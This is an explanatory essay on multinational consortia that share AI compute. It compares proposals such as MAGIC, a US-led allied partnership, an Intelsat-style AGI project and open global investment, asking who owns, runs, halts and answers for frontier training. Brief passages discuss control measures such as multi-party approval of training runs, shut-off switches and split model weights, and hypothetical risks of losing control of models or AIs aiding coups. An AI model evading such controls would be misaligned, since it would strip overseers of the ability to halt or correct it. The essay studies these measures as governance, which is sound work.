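# Multinational consortia for shared AI compute: does wider participation strengthen or weaken accountability for safety?

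## What a shared-compute consortium is, and what accountability for safety requires

In a shared-compute consortium, several countries, or countries and companies, jointly fund, own or use a computing facility for artificial intelligence. The main reason to share is that the largest facilities cost billions of dollars. The AI systems developed there can harm people far from those who paid for the facility. Writers disagree about how sharing affects safety. Some expect members to restrain one another, while others expect that with so many members, no particular one will be held accountable when something goes wrong. A third group would have one operator run the facility and an outside inspector check its work.

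In a hypothetical case, five countries each pay a fifth of the cost of a data centre in one of them, and a company they set up runs the site. A private laboratory rents half of the chips for three months, trains a model there and releases it. Some weeks later, criminals use the model to break into the control systems of water companies on another continent. Who was responsible for noticing, during those three months, that the model was good at such attacks? Who could have stopped the work? Who must now explain what happened, and who compensates the water companies? Each question has seven possible answers (the five governments, the operating company and the laboratory), not counting regulators.

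### Compute, and why countries would pool it

Compute means the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and it takes more compute than any other step in development. A frontier model is one at or near the current state of the art in key capabilities, as defined in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025), a memo that urges mid-sized economies to build such models together.

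The memo's economic argument rests on the difference between training costs and running costs. Training a model costs the same however many countries use it. Running it costs more as more people use it, so each country can pay for its own use. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI site that summarises the memo, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies.

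Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading cluster (a group of chips that works as a single system) from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They multiply the 2025 figures by 2.4 each year for runs and by 1.9 for clusters. Six equal partners would pay $1.1 billion each for the 2028 run. Abecassis and colleagues repeat their data source's warning that such numbers need caution. A member's real bill would be a good deal higher, because the figures cover only one run and one cluster, while a frontier laboratory pays for many experiments and failed attempts in each generation of models.

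Dependence is the other motive. A government that runs its health service or its defence planning on a foreign model has to trust that the supplier will not cut off access, degrade the service or copy the data. Free "open" models, which anyone can download, soften the problem, though they trail the best closed ones. (The memo is not quite settled on by how much: three months in one passage, more than six in another.)

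Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The American and Chinese shares match a May 2025 count of large chip clusters by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. That count is partial. The memo's chart, which uses Epoch's data from October 2025, adds up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million. Even allowing for some months of growth between the two figures, the chart seems to cover only around a twelfth of the world's AI compute.

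A newer estimate that uses a different method gives similar results. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, in an entry of 27 October 2026, uses customs records and finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, including the EU. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, an article from a Taiwanese news service, reports that the American share of newly acquired compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. The article wrongly places Epoch inside the University of Washington, so the 78% should be confirmed, but it is consistent with the direction of the other figures.

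These are shares by location, which is a poor guide to who is in charge, because a government can have a very large data centre in its territory without any say over what anyone trains there. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Nvidia's "sovereign AI" sales, which are for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest, made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI notes, however, that companies rather than states appear to own most of those projects.

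No multinational consortium is publicly known to train frontier models. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the idea had no direct precedent, and later evidence, though indirect, suggests this is still true. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, with data to August 2026, attributes nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch's database to the United States and China, even though it splits the compute of any multinational model equally among the countries involved.

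The OECD post describes two looser forms of cooperation. In the Trillion Parameter Consortium, supercomputing centres and laboratories from several countries, including the United States, work on very large models for science. In the other, GENCI, the French agency for high-performance computing, and the University of Bristol work on training methods that let each centre contribute to a common model while keeping its own data local. Neither is a jointly owned facility that produces frontier models, so most of the evidence on how a consortium would behave has to come from other industries and from proposals.

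### The roles

In everyday talk "the consortium" sounds like a single thing with a single will. It helps to take it apart into seven roles.

| Role | What it involves | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Puts up the money | The five governments |
| Owner | Holds title to the building and the chips | The five governments jointly |
| Host state | Has the site on its territory and under its law | One of the five |
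| Operator | Runs the site from day to day: power, security, access to the chips | The company that the five set up |
| Developer | Trains the model | The private laboratory |
| User | Runs the finished model or builds products on it | The laboratory's customers, and the criminals |
| Regulator | Makes and enforces binding rules | Authorities in the host state and wherever the laboratory sells the model |

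A member is any state or company that has joined the consortium, whatever its share or vote. One member can fill several roles. The host state in the example is also a funder and an owner, so its regulator may have to inspect a site in which its finance ministry has invested.

Ordinary commercial data centres already divide these roles. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers*. Under a plan that Epoch AI recorded in 2025 for a large site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle would lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 was to build a five-gigawatt campus and operate it with several American companies. The owner and the developer can be separate even within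 a single firm. Google rents out or uses elsewhere a large part of its compute, which its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use. A consortium would add several governments to arrangements like these, each with its own parliament and budget.

### Four legal forms

The founders of a consortium have to choose a legal form, which determines who can join and whom an injured outsider can sue.

States create a treaty organisation by signing and ratifying a treaty. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual example. The organisation is a legal person separate from its members, and it normally has immunity from national courts so that the host state cannot control it through them. This immunity also means that an outsider with a grievance may have no ordinary court to go to. Companies generally take part as contractors rather than members, and any change to the treaty requires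 a new agreement among governments.

The EU has its own form of consortium, the joint undertaking, which the Council of the EU creates by regulation under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its members can include the Union itself, individual countries and associations of companies. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, created in 2018, buys supercomputers that national centres run, so the owner and the operator are different bodies. EU law binds the undertaking, and the EU's Court of Justice can hear claims against it.

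In a contractual consortium, the parties sign an agreement without creating a new legal person. Each keeps its own staff and property, and one of them usually takes the lead. Oil companies commonly run offshore fields this way. The form is quick to set up and easy to leave. An outsider has to sue one or more of the parties separately and is not bound by their agreement about sharing losses.

An incorporated joint venture is a company with shares and a board, formed under the law of one country. Both states and firms can hold shares. The company is liable for its own debts, and shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. This attracts investors, but anyone with a claim larger than the company's assets may not be paid in full.

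Founders can combine these forms. Urenco, which enriches uranium for nuclear power stations, is a company operating under a 1970 treaty between Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. Governments supervise it through a separate committee. In the invented case, the five countries might sign a treaty, own the chips under a contract and hand the site to a company. A lawyer for the water companies would then have to work through all three.

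### Accountability, responsibility and liability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens narrows "accountability", a word people use for almost anything good in government, to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can be a minister, a court, a board or an inspectorate. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face formal consequences, such as a fine or dismissal, or informal ones, such as bad publicity.

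An arrangement that lacks any of these parts is weaker than accountability. If the operating company publishes a thorough safety report every year, but no particular body has the job of reading it and asking about it, the company is being open, which is welcome, but Bovens would not call it accountability. If the five governments send delegates to a committee that can question the operator at length but can do nothing about the answers, the operator faces no consequences, or only embarrassment.

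Responsibility, unlike accountability, is the duty to do a task. If the laboratory has a head of safety whose job is to test the model for dangerous abilities, she is responsible for the tests even if nobody ever asks her about them. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for a loss or bear a penalty, and it can arise without anyone explaining what happened. If the laboratory's insurer pays the water companies under a confidential settlement, the public learns nothing about why the model got out. A consortium can therefore have plenty of responsible people and ample insurance and still lack accountability in Bovens's sense.

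Bovens's definition mainly covers conduct that the actor must explain afterwards, and he separates accountability from control, meaning the power to direct what others do. This leaves a gap for hazardous technology, where it matters at least as much that someone can foresee a disaster and has the authority to prevent it. Safety accountability here keeps his core requirement that an identified body must explain its safety decisions to another body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Four questions can test any consortium, two about the period before the harm and two about the period after it.

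### Four questions for any consortium

Accountability for safety requires someone to notice safety problems. The operator can measure how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and Sastry and colleagues stress that compute is easy to measure and report. But these measurements don't show what a model can do. Somebody has to test the model to find that out, and in the invented case only the laboratory has access to it. Unless the rental contract requires the laboratory to share its test results, the five governments and the company they set up to run the site depend on the laboratory's goodwill.

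Who can stop the work depends on both decision rights and unilateral control. Decision rights are powers under a treaty or contract to approve, veto, stop or inspect something. Unilateral control is one member's ability to start, stop, redirect or seize the work without the others' consent. The two can differ sharply, as when four of the five countries hold a veto on paper but the host state controls the police, the power lines and access to the site.

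The five countries' control also depends on timing. Whoever controls the chips can end the run while it lasts. Sastry and colleagues point out that an owner of chips can physically shut people out of them, but restricting access to a trained model is much harder because the model is a set of files that people can copy. Once the laboratory has moved the finished model to rented machines elsewhere, the five countries could not stop the break-ins even by switching off the whole site.

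Each government answers to its own parliament, the operating company to a board on which the governments sit, and the laboratory to its investors and to regulators wherever it does business. That makes at least seven separate lines of accountability. All of them could work properly without any forum hearing a full account, since the parliaments cannot summon the laboratory's engineers and the laboratory's regulator may have no authority over the operator.

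Suppose the water companies lose $1 billion and a court finds the five governments liable in equal parts. Under several liability, each government owes only its own share, here $200 million, and if one refuses to pay, the water companies go without that part. Under joint and several liability, they can claim the whole $1 billion from any one of the five, which must then recover what it can from the other four. The water companies would prefer the second rule, but it might deter a small country from joining.

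## The main proposals, and who would own, run and decide in each

Whether a small country would face such a claim depends on the kind of consortium it joins. Since 2023 researchers have published designs that range from a world monopoly on advanced AI to an ordinary company with foreign shareholders. Most describe at length who could join and what members would gain, but give less detail about who would own the chips, who would run the site and how members would settle disagreements. Several of the designs aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work people do.

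### The early designs, 2023 and 2024

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to widen access to advanced AI. Many countries cannot afford to develop advanced systems, and private firms may neglect their languages or charge prices they can't pay. The Collaborative would be an international public-private partnership. It would pool money from member states and development programmes, then either develop AI systems or buy access from companies that already have them. One of its models is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies on behalf of low-income countries. A Collaborative that worked this way might own no chips. Its members would in effect be one large customer, and their influence over safety would be limited to the terms they could get into the purchase contract.

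Ho and colleagues also saw a more ambitious use for the Collaborative, which could offer countries access to its technology in return for accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. But the most capable systems are general-purpose, so a body that spreads them widely may spread dangerous abilities too. To address this, Ho and colleagues propose a clear mandate, members who understand the risks, and restrictions on moving the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model.

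In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of computing power. Its member states would ban such training everywhere else and order cloud companies to stop any run above the limit. Every state could join by treaty, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggest the United States and China as possible champions. MAGIC would run a single, heavily guarded facility in a neutral location, cut off from the internet, although Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories.

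MAGIC has the strictest stopping rule of any of the designs. Its researchers would start with models at the level of GPT-4, then the leading model, and look for safer ways to build them. They would move on to more capable models only after proving these safe, and if they could not, they would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. But Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule and don't say who would judge the proof. They also suggest that many states could take part in the ban while only a few take part in the most advanced research. A state outside the inner group would have to enforce the ban at home but might not see the research behind a claim that a model was safe.

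Belfield (2024) proposed a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025. The United States would join with allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and some EU countries, and with companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. They would pool money to buy the next generation of chips, build a cluster in the United States and train a frontier model on it. American security agencies would guard the site.

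Belfield considered several voting rules: consensus, one vote per state, and the World Bank's method of giving bigger contributors more votes. All of them risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so he thought it more likely that Washington would decide and notify or consult its allies, who could raise concerns or leave. His closest comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and belong to one of three tiers. The tiers reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive, which contracts they can bid for and how early they get the aircraft.

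Belfield wanted a risk assessment before each training run and safety tests before, during and after it. A separate International AI Agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), could oversee the partnership and the licensed bodies that would run its models in member countries. The partnership would begin with a pilot project and grow in steps. If it went well, chip makers could sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, or only to it, which would draw in the remaining private projects. The partnership could therefore end up close to the monopoly that Hausenloy and colleagues wanted, without a formal ban on private training runs.

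### An Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026) is the most concrete current proposal and includes a draft treaty. MacAskill published it as work in progress that he did not plan to develop further, and he expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He modelled the project on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly owned communications satellites from the 1960s.

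Five of the nine proposed founding states (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with one another, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making chips. Taiwan, where TSMC makes many of the most advanced chips, would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan and China could both become ordinary members. So could companies with a market value above $1 trillion, but they could only buy shares, not vote.

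The project would have its own data centres, half of them in the United States and the rest in other founding states. It would own the models and all other intellectual property, and would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the models. Forethought does not specify whether the hired company would also run the data centres. Members would vote in proportion to their shares, giving the United States a majority on ordinary questions. Major decisions, such as choosing a developer or releasing a model, would need a supermajority. Shut-off switches and divided model weights would guard against an American takeover of the project.

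The project would also restrict AI development outside it. Member states would need its approval and oversight for any training run above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and its overseers would have to verify that the resulting model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Non-member countries that stayed below the same limit would receive part of the profits and access to some models. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. A country could therefore be subject to the project's rules without a vote in it.

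The draft treaty sets a high standard for safety. Developers must have tested the models extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of them, and the models must be unable to help anyone carry out catastrophic plans, such as the use of new biological weapons. Even a hostile state must be unable to steal them. Members would adopt a "responsible scaling policy" for development by supermajority. Such policies normally require stronger safeguards as models become more capable. However, the draft gives nobody the job of certifying that a particular model meets the standard. The only expert committee it mentions would decide whether AGI had arrived.

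### Consortia without the superpowers

Some governments might hesitate to pay into a project in which the United States makes most of the decisions. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership for "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but without the means to stay at the frontier alone. It would have a few core facilities, rather than one per member, so that enough researchers would work in the same place. Members could contribute money, compute, data or staff, and some could join as research partners rather than founders. Governments would oversee the partnership, but its appointed leaders would run it with considerable independence, to avoid the long searches for consensus that have slowed other multinational projects.

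The proposal names no founders, gives no voting rule and leaves unclear who would own the chips. Much of the compute it relies on already has owners or soon will: the Jupiter supercomputer in Germany, with 24,000 chips, the Alice Recoque machine in France, and the EU's planned gigafactories (very large AI computing centres). If the partnership borrowed time on these machines instead of buying its own, their operators could still switch them off.

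The plan by Abecassis and colleagues includes responsible development as a strategic goal and a way to attract researchers, but it sets no tests that a model would have to pass. The founders would also decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. This is partly a safety decision, because nobody can withdraw a model once it has been released openly.

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to an ordinary business, a "Public AI Company" inspired by Airbus, which began as a joint European effort to compete with Boeing. The paper lists ten countries, including Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Singapore, and leaves room for others. Each country would nominate at least one national body, which could be a private firm such as France's Mistral, a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN, or a new partnership. The shared company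 would pool compute and handle pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of training) and marketing. The national bodies would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines own and fly the aircraft that Airbus builds.

Tan and colleagues leave the legal form open. It could be a merger, a cooperative like the early Visa, a federation or, as they think most likely, a custom structure. They admit that spreading ownership and accountability tends to cause problems of incentives and coordination, and they would start with four laboratories rather than twenty. They also want managers to base commercial decisions on customers' needs, without political favours. That would protect the company from governments that want a data centre in a particular region, but it might also hinder a government that wanted to delay a product over safety.

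Under the heading of public accountability, Tan and colleagues praise CERN and the European Space Agency for transparent governance, which they credit with keeping both organizations politically supported and funded. In Bovens's terms, such transparency is openness rather than full accountability.

One of the same writers also co-wrote *AI Multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan), a shorter text with a broader proposal. It calls for a small coalition of mid-sized countries and public-interest partners to build and co-own AI infrastructure over 36 months, and to govern it together. The shared assets would include compute, data, models, applications and evaluation. If the members jointly owned the means of evaluating models, they would depend less on a developer's own test results, which were the weak point in the invented case. The first pilots would be in trade in green energy, putting a value on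 nature, and watching for biological threats. Elsewhere, Taylor and Tan (2025) advise governments to begin with problems for which good data and technology already exist, and where each participant gains more than it gives up by cooperating.

Europe's version of the idea has been called "CERN for AI". Belfield cites a 2024 report that the European Commission was considering proposals, explicitly inspired by CERN, to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. The Commission has since compared its gigafactories to CERN. CERN owns its accelerators, its staff run them, and each member state has one vote in its council. If an AI laboratory copied this closely, a single body would be the owner, operator and developer, so it would at least be clear whom to question after an accident.

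The name doesn't commit anyone to such a structure, though, and the CERN model has critics. Belfield points out that CERN can include political rivals because particle physics has little military use, whereas frontier AI has a great deal. Tan and colleagues object on commercial grounds, grouping the CERN plans with research consortia that have the wrong incentives for making a product and too little access to capital.

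### Shares instead of seats

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI, rather than a consortium of states, and that people, investment funds and governments anywhere in the world be able to buy shares in them. He thinks this is already fairly close to the present situation. In his main example, one company, AGI Corp, is listed in the United States, owns data centres in several countries and manages its own research. Governments that are rivals of the United States could also invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.

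An investor with a fifth of the shares could have more or less than a fifth of the votes. As an illustration, Bostrom imagines three classes of share, with one, ten and 1,000 votes each. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would cast about 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely spread, but the 1,000-vote shares could go to "key parties" as founders' shares. A foreign government that invested billions could therefore have a claim on profits but almost no influence over safety.

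This proposal relies mainly on the host government for safety. That government would set the standards, and could block a product it considered unsafe or halt work on more advanced models until the company met its conditions. The company could also decline to sell something harmful. Other governments could regulate the company's products at home and press the US government through diplomacy. If the company had a legal duty to serve the public, they could sue it in American courts for neglecting that duty. As a last resort, they could seize any data centres on their territory.

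The host government would also promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign shareholders to sell. These promises could conflict with its power to halt the work. A shutdown of a few months looks like regulation, but shareholders might argue that one lasting several years amounts to expropriation. Bostrom wants the law to make expropriation as difficult and costly as possible, so a careful government lawyer might advise against a long shutdown even where the safety case for it was strong.

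### Bodies that would own no chips

Not every proposed consortium would share compute. The International Compute Governance Consortium, for example, would set standards for computing facilities that belong to others. Ho and colleagues describe a similar body, separate from their Collaborative, called an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would write safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor whether they did. Belfield would add enforcement by allowing only states whose regulation the International AI Agency had certified to import the most advanced chips.

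Such a body could question a compute consortium but not replace one, since it would have no operator to direct and no training run of its own to stop. Ho and colleagues' proposed AI Safety Project falls between the two types. It would give researchers from many countries shared compute and access to advanced models, but only for AI safety research.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have agreed to much less than has been proposed. In early 2026, Canada and Germany formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance, a political commitment to cooperate on AI and reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. It does not in itself put a data centre under joint ownership. Pax Silica, a declaration that the United States launched in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and other partners, covers secure supply chains for chips, minerals and energy. The American AI Exports Program, which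 President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, supports groups of companies that sell complete packages of American chips, models and services abroad. The order calls these groups consortia, but the foreign government is their customer.

A country can get more chips through any of these arrangements, but none gives it a share in a common machine or a say in how another member trains a model. Outside the EU's joint supercomputer programme, the nearest thing to shared compute came from laboratories and cloud companies. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) describes how they pooled capacity so that people around the world could use Apertus, an open model built in Switzerland, for free. A question to Apertus might go to Amazon's machines in Switzerland, to the cloud company Exoscale in Austria or to AI Singapore.

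Under this arrangement, the partners share computing power to run the model rather than to train it, and they don't have to own anything together. A partner can withdraw its own machines, but it can't stop others from using the model, because the model is open. The nonprofit behind the service, the Public AI Inference Utility, is small, and Taylor and Tan want governments and firms to expand it, though they accept that this would not close the gap with the leading models. In the Dhaka Courier version of their essay, they call for an international public-private laboratory to pre-train a family of open models. Governments would then have to return to the questions of ownership and control that the Apertus partners have been able to avoid.

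### Who answers for an accident

The proposals barely cover what happens after a model has done harm. Forethought's treaty draft lists nine kinds of major decision, including amendments to the treaty and the transfer of intellectual property to companies, but not compensation for victims or an inquiry into an accident. If criminals used one of the project's models to attack the water companies in the invented case, at least three parties would have contributed: the hired company that trained the model, the organisation that owned it and the governments that voted to release it. The draft does not divide responsibility among them or specify whether the organisation would have the usual immunity of a treaty body.

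The MAGIC paper and the bridge-power memo have no rule on liability either. Belfield expressly leaves it out of his discussion of domestic regulation. His partnership would have one clear decision-maker, the American government, so American voters and legislators would at least know whom to blame. That would be less help to an injured company in Spain or Japan, particularly if a licensed body in its own country had altered the model before the accident.

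The Public AI Company would raise a similar problem. Its members would train a base model together, and each national body would then own the version it adapted. If the joint training produced a dangerous ability that caused harm through the Spanish version, for example, the Spanish body would be the obvious one to sue, even though laboratories in other countries had done the work that went wrong. Bostrom's model has the simplest legal position, that of an ordinary company. Its limited liability would also protect the governments that held its shares.

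These gaps are understandable, because the papers are mainly meant to show that a consortium is possible or worth having. But founders who used one as a template would have to write most of the rules on accidents themselves.

### The designs compared

| Design | Members | Owner of the chips | Who runs the work | How members decide | Safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative, from Ho and colleagues | States, companies and development programmes | Open; it might only buy access | The partnership, or AI companies under contract | Not specified | Clear mandate; limits on moving model weights |
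| MAGIC, from Hausenloy and colleagues | Any state that signs the treaty | The consortium, by implication | The consortium's own researchers | Not specified | Ban on advanced training elsewhere; work stops if researchers cannot prove safety |
| US-led allied partnership, from Belfield | United States, allies and companies | The partnership | Companies, with American agencies in charge of security | US government decides; allies are notified or consulted | Risk assessments and tests; possible oversight by an international agency |
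| Intelsat for AGI, from Forethought | Nine founding states; other states and large companies can join | The project, by implication | One or more AI companies under contract | Votes follow shares; supermajority for major decisions | Treaty definition of "safe"; scaling policy that members adopt |
| Bridge-power partnership, from Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized economies, not named | Unclear; partly existing public machines | Appointed leaders with wide independence | Not specified | Responsible development as a goal |
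| Public AI Company, from Tan and colleagues | National bodies from ten named countries and others | Unclear; members pool compute | Shared company for pre-training; national bodies for local use | Depends on the legal form | No specific procedure |
| "CERN for AI" | European states, perhaps with others | The organisation, if it copies CERN | The organisation's staff, if it copies CERN | One vote per state, if it copies CERN | Varies with the plan |
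| Open Global Investment, from Bostrom | Shareholders of any nationality, including governments | The company | The company | Shareholder votes, possibly very unequal | Host government sets standards and can halt work |

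## The case that more members mean less unilateral control and more scrutiny

Several of these designs would concentrate the most powerful AI in a single project, which seems to conflict with the aim of preventing its abuse. Their supporters reply that the realistic alternative may be a project under one government, and that a project shared by several governments is harder to misuse. They argue that members fear one another, that more members make secrets harder to keep, that any member can ask for a halt, and that together they may get far enough ahead of competitors to be able to halt.

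### Mutual fear

MacAskill gives the fullest version of this argument in his Forethought proposal. He expects each country in a coalition of democracies to demand checks and balances, because it fears that the others could use AGI to disempower it. He also thinks that few leaders of democracies want absolute power. If a country builds AGI alone, its leader could still be one of those few. A coalition depends more on the leader whose desire for power is the median among its members.

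Suppose, for illustration, that each leader has a 10% chance of wanting absolute power, independently of the others. A project run by one country then has a 10% risk of being led by someone who wants it. In a group of three with equal votes, the median leader wants absolute power only if at least two of the three do, which has a 2.8% chance. The chance falls to 0.9% with five members and about 0.1% with nine.

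In a 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that even with five countries, it was unlikely that all would become authoritarian. He also expected the five to restrain one another through the AI's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave. Each country would want a rule against the AI helping anyone stage a coup, so an American president could not use it to overthrow American democracy.

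Most of this benefit comes from the first few members. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes a similar point about representation. Moving from one person in charge to a government representing 100 million people increases the number represented 100-million-fold, while extending it to all 8 billion people increases that number only another 80-fold. According to the same note, a wider membership could also be less democratic. In a survey it cites, 64% of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

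Two members may be enough to check each other if they are rivals and each has real powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty to limit AI development, not to share a facility. Its governing council would start with only the United States and China. A technical body would set the limits, and either country could veto the body's decisions, so neither would need to trust the other's good intentions.

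The figures above also assume that members have equal votes and that their leaders go wrong independently. In MacAskill's own design the United States has 52% of the votes, so the median vote on ordinary questions is always American. A larger group also gives less protection than the figures suggest if voters in several democracies turn to authoritarian leaders at about the same time, as could happen after a shared economic crisis.

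### Secrets

Belfield uses the Manhattan Project to show how closed a national project can be. The US government funded much of it through a secret account hidden from the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress. He thinks a joint AI project could not work this way. Its members would have to tell one another when a training run would happen, how long it would last, and how much compute and which data it would use. Staff would also have to produce evidence and discuss it with people from other governments, instead of following orders from the top of one hierarchy.

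Abecassis and colleagues add that members with different strategic interests make it harder for a project to withhold its technology. This claim is about access, though, and applies less well to safety problems. A member that the others shut out of a new model will complain. But if a test finds a flaw that would delay the model's release, every member could lose money or prestige when the news gets out, so they may all prefer to keep quiet.

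Members also learn little about what a model will be able to do from knowing that its training run is under way. Sastry and colleagues point out that anyone with a vote or veto over a run needs to know its relevant features, some of which may be commercially sensitive. They suggest research into "zero-knowledge" proofs, which would let a developer prove a claim about a run without revealing the underlying details. Until such methods work, somebody has to decide how much each member may see.

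Security concerns push a consortium towards showing its members less. Forethought lists weaker information security among the costs of having more participants, since each is another possible source of leaks. Belfield acknowledges that secrecy can keep people from checking facts, and partly blames it for the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" panics of the Cold War. A consortium could therefore admit ten governments but, for fear of spies, let only two or three see the test results.

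### Asking for a halt

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues suggested that a joint project could pause before its next phase if any member had significant concerns about safety or security. Members could also withhold their next payment. This is attractive because the objector would not need to persuade a majority first. But the suggestion did not include a rule on who decides whether a concern is significant or how long the pause would last. The allies in Belfield's partnership could leave in protest, but a country that leaves can no longer observe the work and may not stop it.

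Sastry and colleagues also describe a technical version, in which the chips start a large training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. They compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person to open. They call the idea speculative and warn that requiring every party's approval would also let any one party block the others.

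This argument does not require many members. One member with good technical staff and a firm right to stop the work would do more for safety than nine that can only express concern. Extra members help if they notice problems that the others miss.

### The arithmetic of scrutiny

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each member that checks the model has a probability p of spotting it. Each then misses it with probability 1 − p. If n members check independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them spots it is

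1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.3, one member has a 30% chance of finding the flaw. With two members, the chance that at least one finds it is 51%, and with ten it is 97%. The third member adds 15 percentage points, but the tenth adds only about one.

The formula assumes that the checks are independent, that every member has real access to the model, and that all make an equal effort. Independence is the hardest to achieve. If all ten members read the same test results from one developer, they will tend to miss the same things. If those tests cannot reveal 40% of the possible flaws, and each member spots half of the rest, one member alone still finds 30% of all flaws, but extra members help much less because the group can never find more than 60%.

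| Members checking | Chance that someone finds the flaw, with independent checks | The same chance if the tests cannot reveal four flaws in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |

Two members with different tests would have a 51% chance, not far below the 60% for ten members that share one set. Limited access also reduces n, which is really two if eight of the ten governments receive only a summary. Effort may also fall as the group grows, because each member can leave the work to the others.

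The formula counts checks rather than countries, so a single government could in principle get the same result by hiring ten teams. But that government could also dismiss all ten. A team that works for another member keeps its job when it reports bad news, at least if its own government wants to hear it. This seems to be the best reason to prefer several members to one well-staffed project, and it depends on the members having separate staff, tests and budgets.

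There is some historical evidence that two parties, even hostile ones, can be enough to develop a method of joint checking. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union developed and tested ways to detect underground nuclear tests by their tremors. The later worldwide monitoring system has more than 330 facilities, but it has to cover the whole planet, while a consortium with one data centre has a smaller area to monitor.

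More checkers also raise more false alarms. If each member has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless run, the chance of at least one needless objection is about 10% with two members and 40% with ten. That may be acceptable when the run could cause a catastrophe, but it would be hard to accept for routine experiments. A consortium that let any member halt the work would therefore probably have to limit that right to the most dangerous steps.

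### A lead long enough to pause

A developer that is only weeks ahead of its competitors may feel unable to stop for safety work. MacAskill and Belfield argue that a coalition could pool enough resources to get well ahead and then slow down. Forethought suggests training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks more control over its development would be worth it. He thinks even a pause of a few months at the critical stage could be extremely valuable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related case for a single global project, which could give more of its resources to safety research because its developers would no longer be competing.

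Extra countries would probably not add much to the American lead over China, based on figures in the bridge-power memo. In the partial count of chips that Abecassis and colleagues use, the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries had 79,000 combined. If those six had given all their chips to an American project, its advantage over China would have grown from about 4.7 times to 5.0 times.

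Merging the efforts of competing American companies would bring the larger gain, and Washington could attempt that without any foreign members. Allies matter more as suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines. Belfield argues that if the United States excluded its allies, they could withhold these resources and use them for their own project. A few well-chosen members could therefore protect a lead, even though their data centres would hardly extend it.

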